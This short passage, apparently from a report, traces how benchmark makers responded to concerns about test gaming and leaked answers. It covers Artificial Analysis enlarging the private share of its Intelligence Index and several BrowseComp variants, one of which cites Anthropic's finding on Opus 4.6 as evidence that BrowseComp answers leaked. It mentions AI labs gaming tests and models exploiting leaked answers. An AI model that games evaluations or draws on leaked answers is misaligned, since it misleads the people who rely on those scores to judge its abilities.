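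Private tests have become more common since March, but for a different stated reason. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private or held-out share of its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, to 40%. The company said it wanted to make the tests harder for AI labs to game. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share to 60% and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond. The company had been planning that version of the index for months, and neither announcement mentions Opus 4.6 or BrowseComp.

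BrowseComp-Plus came out seven months before Anthropic's report, so it can't have been a response. LiveBrowseComp came out two months after the report, but its researchers were concerned with what models know from ordinary training, which they say is a problem even when no test material has leaked. *EvoBrowseComp* has the clearest link to the case, because it cites Anthropic's finding as confirmation that BrowseComp's answers have leaked and gives this as a reason for replacing fixed questions with ones that change.
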